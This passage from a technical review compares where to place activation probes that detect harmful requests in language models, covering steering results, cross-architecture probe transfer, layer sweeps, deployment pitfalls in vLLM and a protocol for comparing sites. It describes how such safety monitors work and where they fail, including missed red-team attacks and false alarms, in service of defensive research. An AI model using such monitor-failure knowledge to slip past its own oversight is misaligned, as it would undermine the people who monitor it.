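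Other work also found that accurate probing does not guarantee effective steering. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.954 to 0.982 across all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B for probes trained to recognise hazardous cases. Steering with a related direction at normal strength corrected only 5 of 79 missed hazards, while a random direction corrected 7.

The rule has exceptions even for steering. With a push of 5% of the stream's size, a direction estimated in Llama's residual stream cut unsafe answers from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text intact. At the same strength, the direction from attention outputs cut them only to 20%. This shows that a direction from the stream can work, but a difference of five prompts out of 40 is too small to show that the stream is better. Slightly stronger pushes broke the text.

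The steering results also give no general reason to prefer attention outputs to MLP outputs. When Bosco and Srinivasan estimated and added directions at the MLP output, unsafe answers fell from 100% to 0% in Mistral and from 27.5% to 2.5% in Llama. In the same test, the best results at the attention output were 85% in Mistral and 0% in Llama.

### Moving a probe between architectures

A harm probe trained on one model can work on another with a completely different design. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through Llama and Falcon-Mamba, standardised the activations and looked for the rotation that best aligns them:

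$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert R X_{\text{source}} - X_{\text{target}} \rVert_F$$

The columns of the two matrices are activations for matching prompts. The rotation $R$ preserves lengths and angles, so it can't strengthen a weak signal by stretching the space. After rotation, the Llama probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba.

A harder test left one category of harm out of training at a time. The rotated probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both averaged an AUROC of 0.95, and both did poorly on discrimination, scoring 0.75 and 0.78 respectively. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts reduced the AUROC to 0.33.

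The claim that this proves the models share one representation goes too far. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, and this one was fitted on only about 250 pairs of activations, so it has ample freedom to line up harmful prompts in one model with harmful prompts in the other. A stricter control would mismatch prompts only within the harmful group and within the harmless group.

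The method is still useful when labels are scarce. With 64 labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba, a direction carried over from Llama detected 74.2% of harmful prompts from an unseen category at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 62.8% for a direction estimated directly from those labels. However, the Llama direction was estimated from many more labels in the source model.

### RWKV-6 and its two updates

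RWKV-6 is a recurrent model whose blocks each add to the residual stream twice, as a transformer's do. The time-mix module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the channel-mix module then processes the result. A rotated Llama probe detected harm at the time-mix output with an AUROC of 1.00, and probes on the residual stream at every block boundary also reached 1.00.

Steering seemed to work at the module outputs but not at the end of the block. Directions from the time-mix output reduced unsafe answers from 47.5% to 17.5%, and directions from the channel-mix output reduced them to 7.5%. At the end of the block, adding a vector four times the size of the residual stream had no effect.

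That last result is hard to believe, because adding a vector to the channel-mix output is the same as adding it to the stream at the end of the block. Yet a random push of about 14 at the channel-mix output changed many answers and garbled some, while a random push of about 2,100 at the end of the block had no effect. Most likely, the larger push never reached the rest of the model. The RWKV-6 steering results are therefore poor evidence against the residual stream, and the detection results don't count against it either.

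### Hybrids have several kinds of output

Zamba2 7B has 81 layers, most of which use only a Mamba-2 mixer. Thirteen also use attention, with two sets of attention weights shared among them. A rotated Llama probe again reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the two types of module output behaved differently in other tests:

| Test in Zamba2 7B | Attention output | Mamba output |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers after adding the refusal direction (31.7% before) | 0% | 5% |
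| Unsafe answers after removing a direction carried over from Llama (8.9% before) | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| The same with a random direction | 8.9% | 22.8% |
| False alarms on benign prompts written in the style of a jailbreak | 0% | 100% |

The Mamba outputs appear to carry more of the refusal signal than the attention outputs, possibly because there are more of them. Bosco and Srinivasan estimate that the signal in each layer, relative to the size of the output, is similar for the two types, at 0.37 for Mamba outputs and 0.28 for attention outputs. Added up over all layers, the signal is about seven times as large for Mamba outputs.

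The last row matters most for detection. Both detectors' training data included benign prompts in jailbreak style, but only the detector on attention outputs learned to ignore the style. The other site was therefore the worse place for a detector, even though it had more control over refusal.

The Llama direction in these tests came from Llama's residual stream. Its strong effect in Zamba2 shows that the stream contains a usable refusal signal, even if a simple difference between averages is a poor way to extract it for steering.

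The modules in a hybrid model may also have different roles from those in a transformer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that linear attention, the recurrent part, helps determine what to look up, while ordinary attention looks it up. Ordinary attention outputs might therefore reveal harm that depends on distant text, but nobody appears to have tested this with harm probes.

The Qwen3.5 models are hybrids of this kind. This may be one reason Weng and colleagues saw almost no effect when they swapped attention outputs in Qwen3.5 9B, though a result from one model isn't enough to establish this.

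### Why Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ

The three models that He and colleagues compared are all decoder-only transformers with attention followed by a gated MLP. The best site was the same across models for chemistry, but for biology it was attention outputs on Llama and Gemma and MLP outputs on Qwen.

Normalisation doesn't explain this split, because Llama and Qwen normalise only the input of each module, while Gemma 2 also normalises the output. The models differ in many other ways. Qwen3 normalises the queries and keys inside attention, Gemma 2 alternates between attention over nearby text and attention over the whole text, and the number of layers ranges from 32 to 42. With only three models and this many differences, almost any explanation could fit the results.

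The differences between architectures may also be smaller than the rankings suggest. On Qwen, attention and MLP outputs performed almost equally in biology, and for short harmful requests Weng and colleagues found attention outputs ahead in all three model families.

Training is as plausible a cause as architecture. The companies trained their models on different text, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly to imitate a larger model. Differences in how much chemistry or biology was in the training text could change which modules detect a dangerous request.

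A base model and its chat version share an architecture, so researchers can study the effect of post-training separately. Weng and colleagues found that post-training widened the gap between attention and MLP outputs without reversing it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained harm probes on base models from four families and applied them to a distilled reasoning model and a chat model derived from each base model. The probes' AUROC stayed about the same, even though post-training had turned the harm direction by up to 35°. The study did not compare activation sites.

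No comparable experiment isolates the effect of architecture on the best site. Such an experiment would need models trained on the same text in the same way, with one design choice changed, such as whether they normalise module outputs. The models could be small and would need no safety training, because probes can already detect harmful content in base models. Training the same probes at all three sites in each model would show whether the design choice changes how the sites rank.

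## Methods for choosing a probe location

No published rule predicts the best activation site for a new model and task. A developer can follow convention, test several candidate sites, or read many layers at once to avoid having to pick one. The table lists six methods, ordered roughly by how much compute they need, using Llama 3.1 8B and its 32 layers as the example. Testing more sites requires more training, while combining layers requires more computation every time the probe runs.

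| Method | Classifiers to train | Layers the finished probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed middle layer | 1 | 1 |
| Layer sweep with five-fold cross-validation | 160, plus the final one | 1 |
| The same sweep over three sites | 480, plus the final one | 1 |
| Concatenation of all layers | 1 per site | 32 |
| Learned weighting of layers | 1 per site, with more settings to tune | 32 |
| Selection of individual neurons | 32 small probes, then a larger classifier | Up to 32 |

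### A fixed middle layer

The method that requires the fewest resources is to read the residual stream about halfway through the model, as Kramár and colleagues do in Gemini. It takes one training run and no extra data.

This often works because probe quality tends to change slowly with depth. In early experiments, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes were consistently good up to the final layer. In a small test on GPT-2 in *Undercurrent*, toxicity probes at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11 had AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.854. With 300 test comments, those differences are within sampling error.

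Choosing a single layer from the middle of the network fails when probes perform poorly there, as linear probes did in the Qwen2.5 models that Llorente-Saguer tested. A developer who tried only that layer would probably blame the training data for the poor result.

### Sweeping the layers

A layer sweep trains the same type of probe at every layer and keeps the best one. It needs labelled validation data, and the layer it selects depends on how hard that data is.

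In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared probes across the residual stream layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged each example's activations over its relevant tokens and split the training data into five parts, keeping the two halves of each contrasting pair together. At each layer, they trained a difference-of-means probe on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. They chose the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC.

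| Behaviour | Chosen layer | Cross-validated AUROC | Best probe on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 on two datasets |
| High-stakes conversations | 20 | 0.949 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 0.879 |

Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996 in the deception sweep, so the sweep could barely rank them. Layer 12 came first by a few thousandths, on data much easier than the role-playing dialogues where the best probe later scored 0.706. Harder validation data might have led to a different choice of layer.

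Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge another weakness in their method: they chose the layer using one kind of probe, then used that layer for every kind. For sycophancy, they chose layer 19 using a probe that averages over the reply, but the best detector reads only the last token. Whether layer 19 is also the best layer for that detector is unknown.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical reasoning in Qwen3 4B and 8B. They weren't detecting harm, but they chose a layer more carefully than most studies do. They compared layers by how well a probe at each one detected wrong final answers. They didn't use the labels for types of failure, the study's main subject, so the choice of layer could not inflate the main results.

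In both models, AUROC formed a broad plateau across layers and peaked at layer 23, reaching 0.726 in one and 0.712 in the other. The 95% intervals were about ±0.018 and overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Subhnil and colleagues then tried groups of 2, 3, 5 and 8 adjacent layers and chose the two-layer group, the smallest that they could not distinguish from the best.

They also recorded predictive V-information, which measures how much a given family of classifiers can learn about the label from a layer. It peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one. So even with the same data and model, changing the measure moved the "best" layer by five layers in one direction or the other.

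### Sweeping the sites as well

A joint sweep covers attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer, which makes 96 candidates in Llama 3.1 8B. Song and colleagues did something similar with 15 positions per layer. One run of the language model produces the activations for all candidates, so the extra training is cheap. Storage is the bigger problem. At two bytes per number, one token takes

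$$3 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 786{,}432 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 0.8 MB. An exchange of 3,000 tokens takes 2.4 GB, and 10,000 such exchanges take 24 TB.

A developer can shrink this to about 8 GB by saving only the average activation or the last token's activation for each exchange, but that rules out probes that score short windows of text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead recomputed the activations during training, because moving them out of GPU memory took far longer than running the model again. They could also train several probe variants at once on the same activations, which is useful for comparing sites.

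### The winner of a large sweep is partly lucky

Suppose all 96 candidates are equally good, and each validation AUROC has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.01. The best one will still look better than the rest. The expected value of the largest of 96 such errors is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] \approx 2.49 \times 0.01 \approx 0.025$$

| Candidates | Expected luck of the best one |
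|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.008 |
| 32 | 0.021 |
| 64 | 0.023 |
| 96 | 0.025 |

A standard error of 0.01 in AUROC is realistic. The confidence intervals reported by Subhnil and colleagues correspond to a standard error of about 0.009, and reaching 0.01 at an AUROC of 0.9 requires roughly 500 harmful and 500 benign validation examples.

In practice, the candidates' errors are correlated, because all candidates share the same validation examples and neighbouring layers are similar. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.75$ it halves to about 0.012, which is still as large as some of the differences researchers report between sites.

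Chance distorts the comparison most when some sites get more tries than others. Comparing one fixed residual layer with the best of 64 module updates gives the updates an advantage of 0.023 by chance alone. If each site gets 32 tries, the effect mostly cancels out.

Testing the chosen location on data not used to choose it removes the bias from its score. Researchers don't always do this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined their probe with a separate classifier and chose the weights on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well, so this can't have mattered much in their case. Untouched test data is even more important in an automated search, like the one Kramár and colleagues ran over classifier designs for Gemini, because the search tries more candidates.

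### Concatenating all layers

If a probe reads every layer, only the site has to be chosen. This cuts the number of candidates from 96 to 3, and the amount by which chance is expected to inflate the best candidate's score from 0.025 to 0.008. However, the probe has 32 times as many weights to learn and must read 32 vectors at every token.

The best evidence for concatenating layers comes from probes on Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe on all layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes much more compute to run.

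These were recorded attacks, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist would probably see a false alarm rate above 0.1%.

The arithmetic costs almost nothing. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $2Ld$ operations per token for $L$ layers of width $d$. For Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use $L = 46$ and $d = 4{,}096$, which gives about 377,000. Those inputs are wrong. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, and 46 is the layer count of its predecessor, Gemma 2 27B. The correct figure is

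$$2 \times 62 \times 5{,}376 = 666{,}624$$

The conclusion survives, because running Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier still costs about 12,000 times as much.

A more serious gap is that they never name the site they probe. They mention only "intermediate activations" at each layer, which could mean the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output. In the chemistry tests of He and colleagues, the choice of site made an especially large difference to this type of probe. If the Claude probe reads the residual stream, switching to module outputs might improve it, but an outsider can't tell whether it does.

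### Learning how much each layer counts

A probe can learn a weighted average of the layers instead of giving each layer its own set of classifier weights. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tested this on the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B. Their probes combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, combine the layers' vectors, and then apply a linear classifier.

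The experiments compared three ways of combining activations across tokens and layers. Pooling takes the mean or maximum. A scoring gate learns one weight for each token and each layer. Multi-head attention also lets the tokens, and then the layers, exchange information. The table gives F1 scores for probes trained on WildGuardMix, a large safety dataset, and tested on that dataset and on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts.

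| Combining rule | Added weights | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 3,000 | 82.84 | 53.33 | 29.7 ms |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 85.98 | 64.81 | 30.9 ms |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 88.55 | 72.88 | 40.3 ms |

The dedicated 7B classifier WildGuard scored 88.9 and 70.8 on the same tests. The model took 26.4 ms per prompt without any probe, and running Llama Guard 3 8B first raised the total to 123.2 ms. These times include only one generated token, so a probe on the prompt would add a much smaller share of the total time for a long answer.

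Learning how to combine tokens and layers clearly works better than pooling them, especially on unfamiliar data. But Meyoyan and Del Corro changed both the method for combining tokens and the method for combining layers at once, so the gain may come mostly from weighting tokens. They also have no single-layer probe on the same model to compare with on the safety datasets.

The scoring gate has a built-in limit. It squeezes each layer's score into the range from −1 to 1 before turning the scores into weights, so the most that one of $N$ layers can receive is

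$$\frac{e}{e + (N-1)\,e^{-1}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + N - 1}$$

With 28 layers and the embedding, a single layer can receive at most 21% of the weight. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that the safety signal is spread over many layers because no single layer dominates, but their formula would have prevented one from dominating anyway. The same limit applies to tokens. In an exchange of 3,000 tokens, a harmful passage of 20 tokens could receive at most 4.7% of the weight, so this gate is a poor choice for long text.

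These probes also need a lot of tuning. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset. On ToxicChat, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 for pooling and the scoring gate, depending mostly on the learning rate. This is another reason to doubt the comparison by He and colleagues, who used one learning rate for every site.

### Selecting individual neurons

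The most elaborate method chooses individual entries within each layer's vector. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a detector called SIREN. SIREN first trains a linear probe at each layer on activations averaged over the text, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that pushes most of them towards zero. It then selects entries, starting with the largest weights, until they make up a set share of the total weight, such as 80%.

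It then multiplies each layer's selected entries by

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{f_\ell - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}$$

where $f_\ell$ is the F1 score of that layer's probe on validation data. The worst layer gets a weight of 0 and the best gets 1. A small neural network reads everything that remains.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models, language models that other developers fine-tuned from the same base models to classify harmful text. The scores are average F1 over seven benchmarks.

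| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN had an advantage because it was trained on the training portions of all seven benchmarks and could learn each one's definition of harmful content. When Jiao and colleagues attached SIREN to the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B, the score rose from 77.0 to 87.1. The guard model's activations therefore already held most of the information needed for the benchmarks, and its own verdicts either followed a different policy or used that information poorly. In a fairer test, on reasoning traces from a benchmark that SIREN had not trained on, it beat the 8B guard model by an average of 11.2 points.

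The individual steps matter less than one would expect from the headline numbers. Weighting the layers by validation score, rather than equally, added 1.3 points on both models tested. Selecting neurons added at most 0.7 points over keeping all of them, though it made the detector much smaller. On Llama 3.2 1B, 571 of 32,706 entries gave an F1 of 84.0, compared with 85.7 using all of them.

Combining layers seems to help more. On Qwen3 4B, the best single-layer probe reached about 79, while SIREN, which combines layers, reached 86.7. But the single-layer probes were linear and SIREN ends in a neural network, so part of that gain comes from the classifier.

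In the SIREN paper, Jiao and colleagues mention both residual-stream and feed-forward activations but never compare them, so their work doesn't settle the choice of site either. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers with vectors of 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 entries in all, which is almost exactly the total they report. The detector for that model therefore probably read only one site per layer. The count also suggests that its "neurons" are entries of vectors as wide as the residual stream, rather than the MLP's hidden neurons. If they come from the residual stream, where no axis is special, selecting single entries has little theoretical justification.

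### When harmful examples are scarce

Sweeps become unreliable when a developer has only a handful of harmful examples. An AUROC of 0.9 measured on ten harmful examples has a standard error of about 0.065, even with thousands of benign examples. The highest score among 96 candidates would then depend far more on chance than on any plausible difference between sites.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on few positive examples of spam emails and dishonest answers. They held out no validation data and read one fixed layer per model. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit nearly disappeared.

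They also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. They tested only one site, so these results don't show which site needs the fewest examples. It is sensible to choose the site using a related kind of harm with plenty of data, then train the final probe on the scarce examples.

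### Reading module outputs in a live system

A probe that works in a notebook can read the wrong tensor in production. *Undercurrent* describes how this can happen in vLLM, a popular open-source engine for serving models. To save time, vLLM's Llama-type layers postpone the last addition and return two tensors, the MLP output and the residual stream before that output is added. If code takes only the first tensor, a residual-stream probe would receive the MLP output and give meaningless scores without raising an error.

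*Undercurrent* checks that activations come from the right tensor by running the same prompt in vLLM and in the Hugging Face library, where researchers usually train probes, and requiring the activations to agree to within 0.1%. If the tensor is wrong, the discrepancy is about as large as the activations.

Other difficulties arise at every site. The engine processes tokens from many users in one tensor and rearranges them at each step, so the code must match each row to its user. Engines also speed up generation by replaying recorded GPU operations, which skips the Python code that reads activations, so *Undercurrent* has to turn replay off.

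Copying activations can take longer than the probe's arithmetic. *Undercurrent* copies each activation to the computer's main memory as 32-bit numbers. For one site in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 0.5 MB per token, or 2.6 GB per second on a server that handles 5,000 tokens per second. Computing the weighted sum on the GPU and copying out only the score would avoid this transfer. In tests with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, eight small neural probes added 1.28 ms to the 47 ms needed to generate each token. A GPU generates tokens much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the time per token, but *Undercurrent* has no GPU measurements.

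Reading module outputs directly is safer than saving only the residual stream and recovering the outputs by subtraction. In bfloat16, rounding can change each entry of the stream by up to 0.4%. In Mistral 7B, the stream is about 28 times as large as the attention output, so this error can be up to 11% of a typical entry in that output.

Numerical differences between training and serving are a smaller worry. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 residual-stream probes for sentiment and spam on three models, then changed the batch size and number format. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed on prompts. On generated text, 2.8% changed, mainly because rounding sometimes led the model to pick a different word, so the probe then read a different answer. Where the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed.

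The combination of Gemma 3 4B and the 16-bit format float16 failed completely because the model's activations were too large for the format, which left most of the saved values unusable. Khatri did not test module outputs, so their sensitivity to rounding is unknown.

### A protocol for comparing sites

The following procedure suits a developer with at least several hundred harmful examples. It compares sites before layers, which keeps the number of candidates small.

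1. Decide which false-positive rate the probe will run at. In Anthropic's production system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system refuses 0.05%. A probe that only filters should compete at a rate near 5%, and one that blocks users at 0.1% or less.

2. Collect training data and two further datasets that differ from it in different ways, such as new attack styles in one and real user traffic in the other. Use one to select the site and lock the other away. Keep variants of the same prompt in the same dataset. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 benign examples produce about ten false alarms, which is enough to measure the rate to within about a third.

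3. Extract all three sites from the same text in the same run of the model, and check the tensors and token positions by hand on a few examples. Subhnil and colleagues discovered that a padding error had shifted their readings by up to 512 tokens. For about half of their traces, the activations for the final step came from an earlier step.

4. Train one all-layer probe per site, with the same classifier and aggregation rule. Add a residual-stream probe on a single middle layer as the simple baseline.

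5. Give every candidate the same tuning effort. Standardise the activations, try the same number of learning rates and penalties, and train until the loss stops falling. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range for one site, widen the range for all of them.

6. Repeat the training with at least five seeds, and select the site with the best average on the selection data at the intended false-positive rate. If the finished probe has to read a single layer, sweep the layers of that site now, still on the selection data.

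7. Score the winner and the baseline once on the locked dataset. Resample the test examples to see how much the gap depends on them.

8. Switch to the more complicated site only if the gap is clearly larger than the noise and large enough to justify the engineering. Fix that minimum before looking at the results.

For example, suppose the detection rate of a probe on MLP outputs differs from the baseline's by 2.1, −0.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points over five seeds. The lead averages 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.43 and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.1. Because the interval includes zero, the developer should keep the residual stream. A lead like the 12 points that He and colleagues found in chemistry on Llama would justify the switch if it also appeared on the locked dataset.
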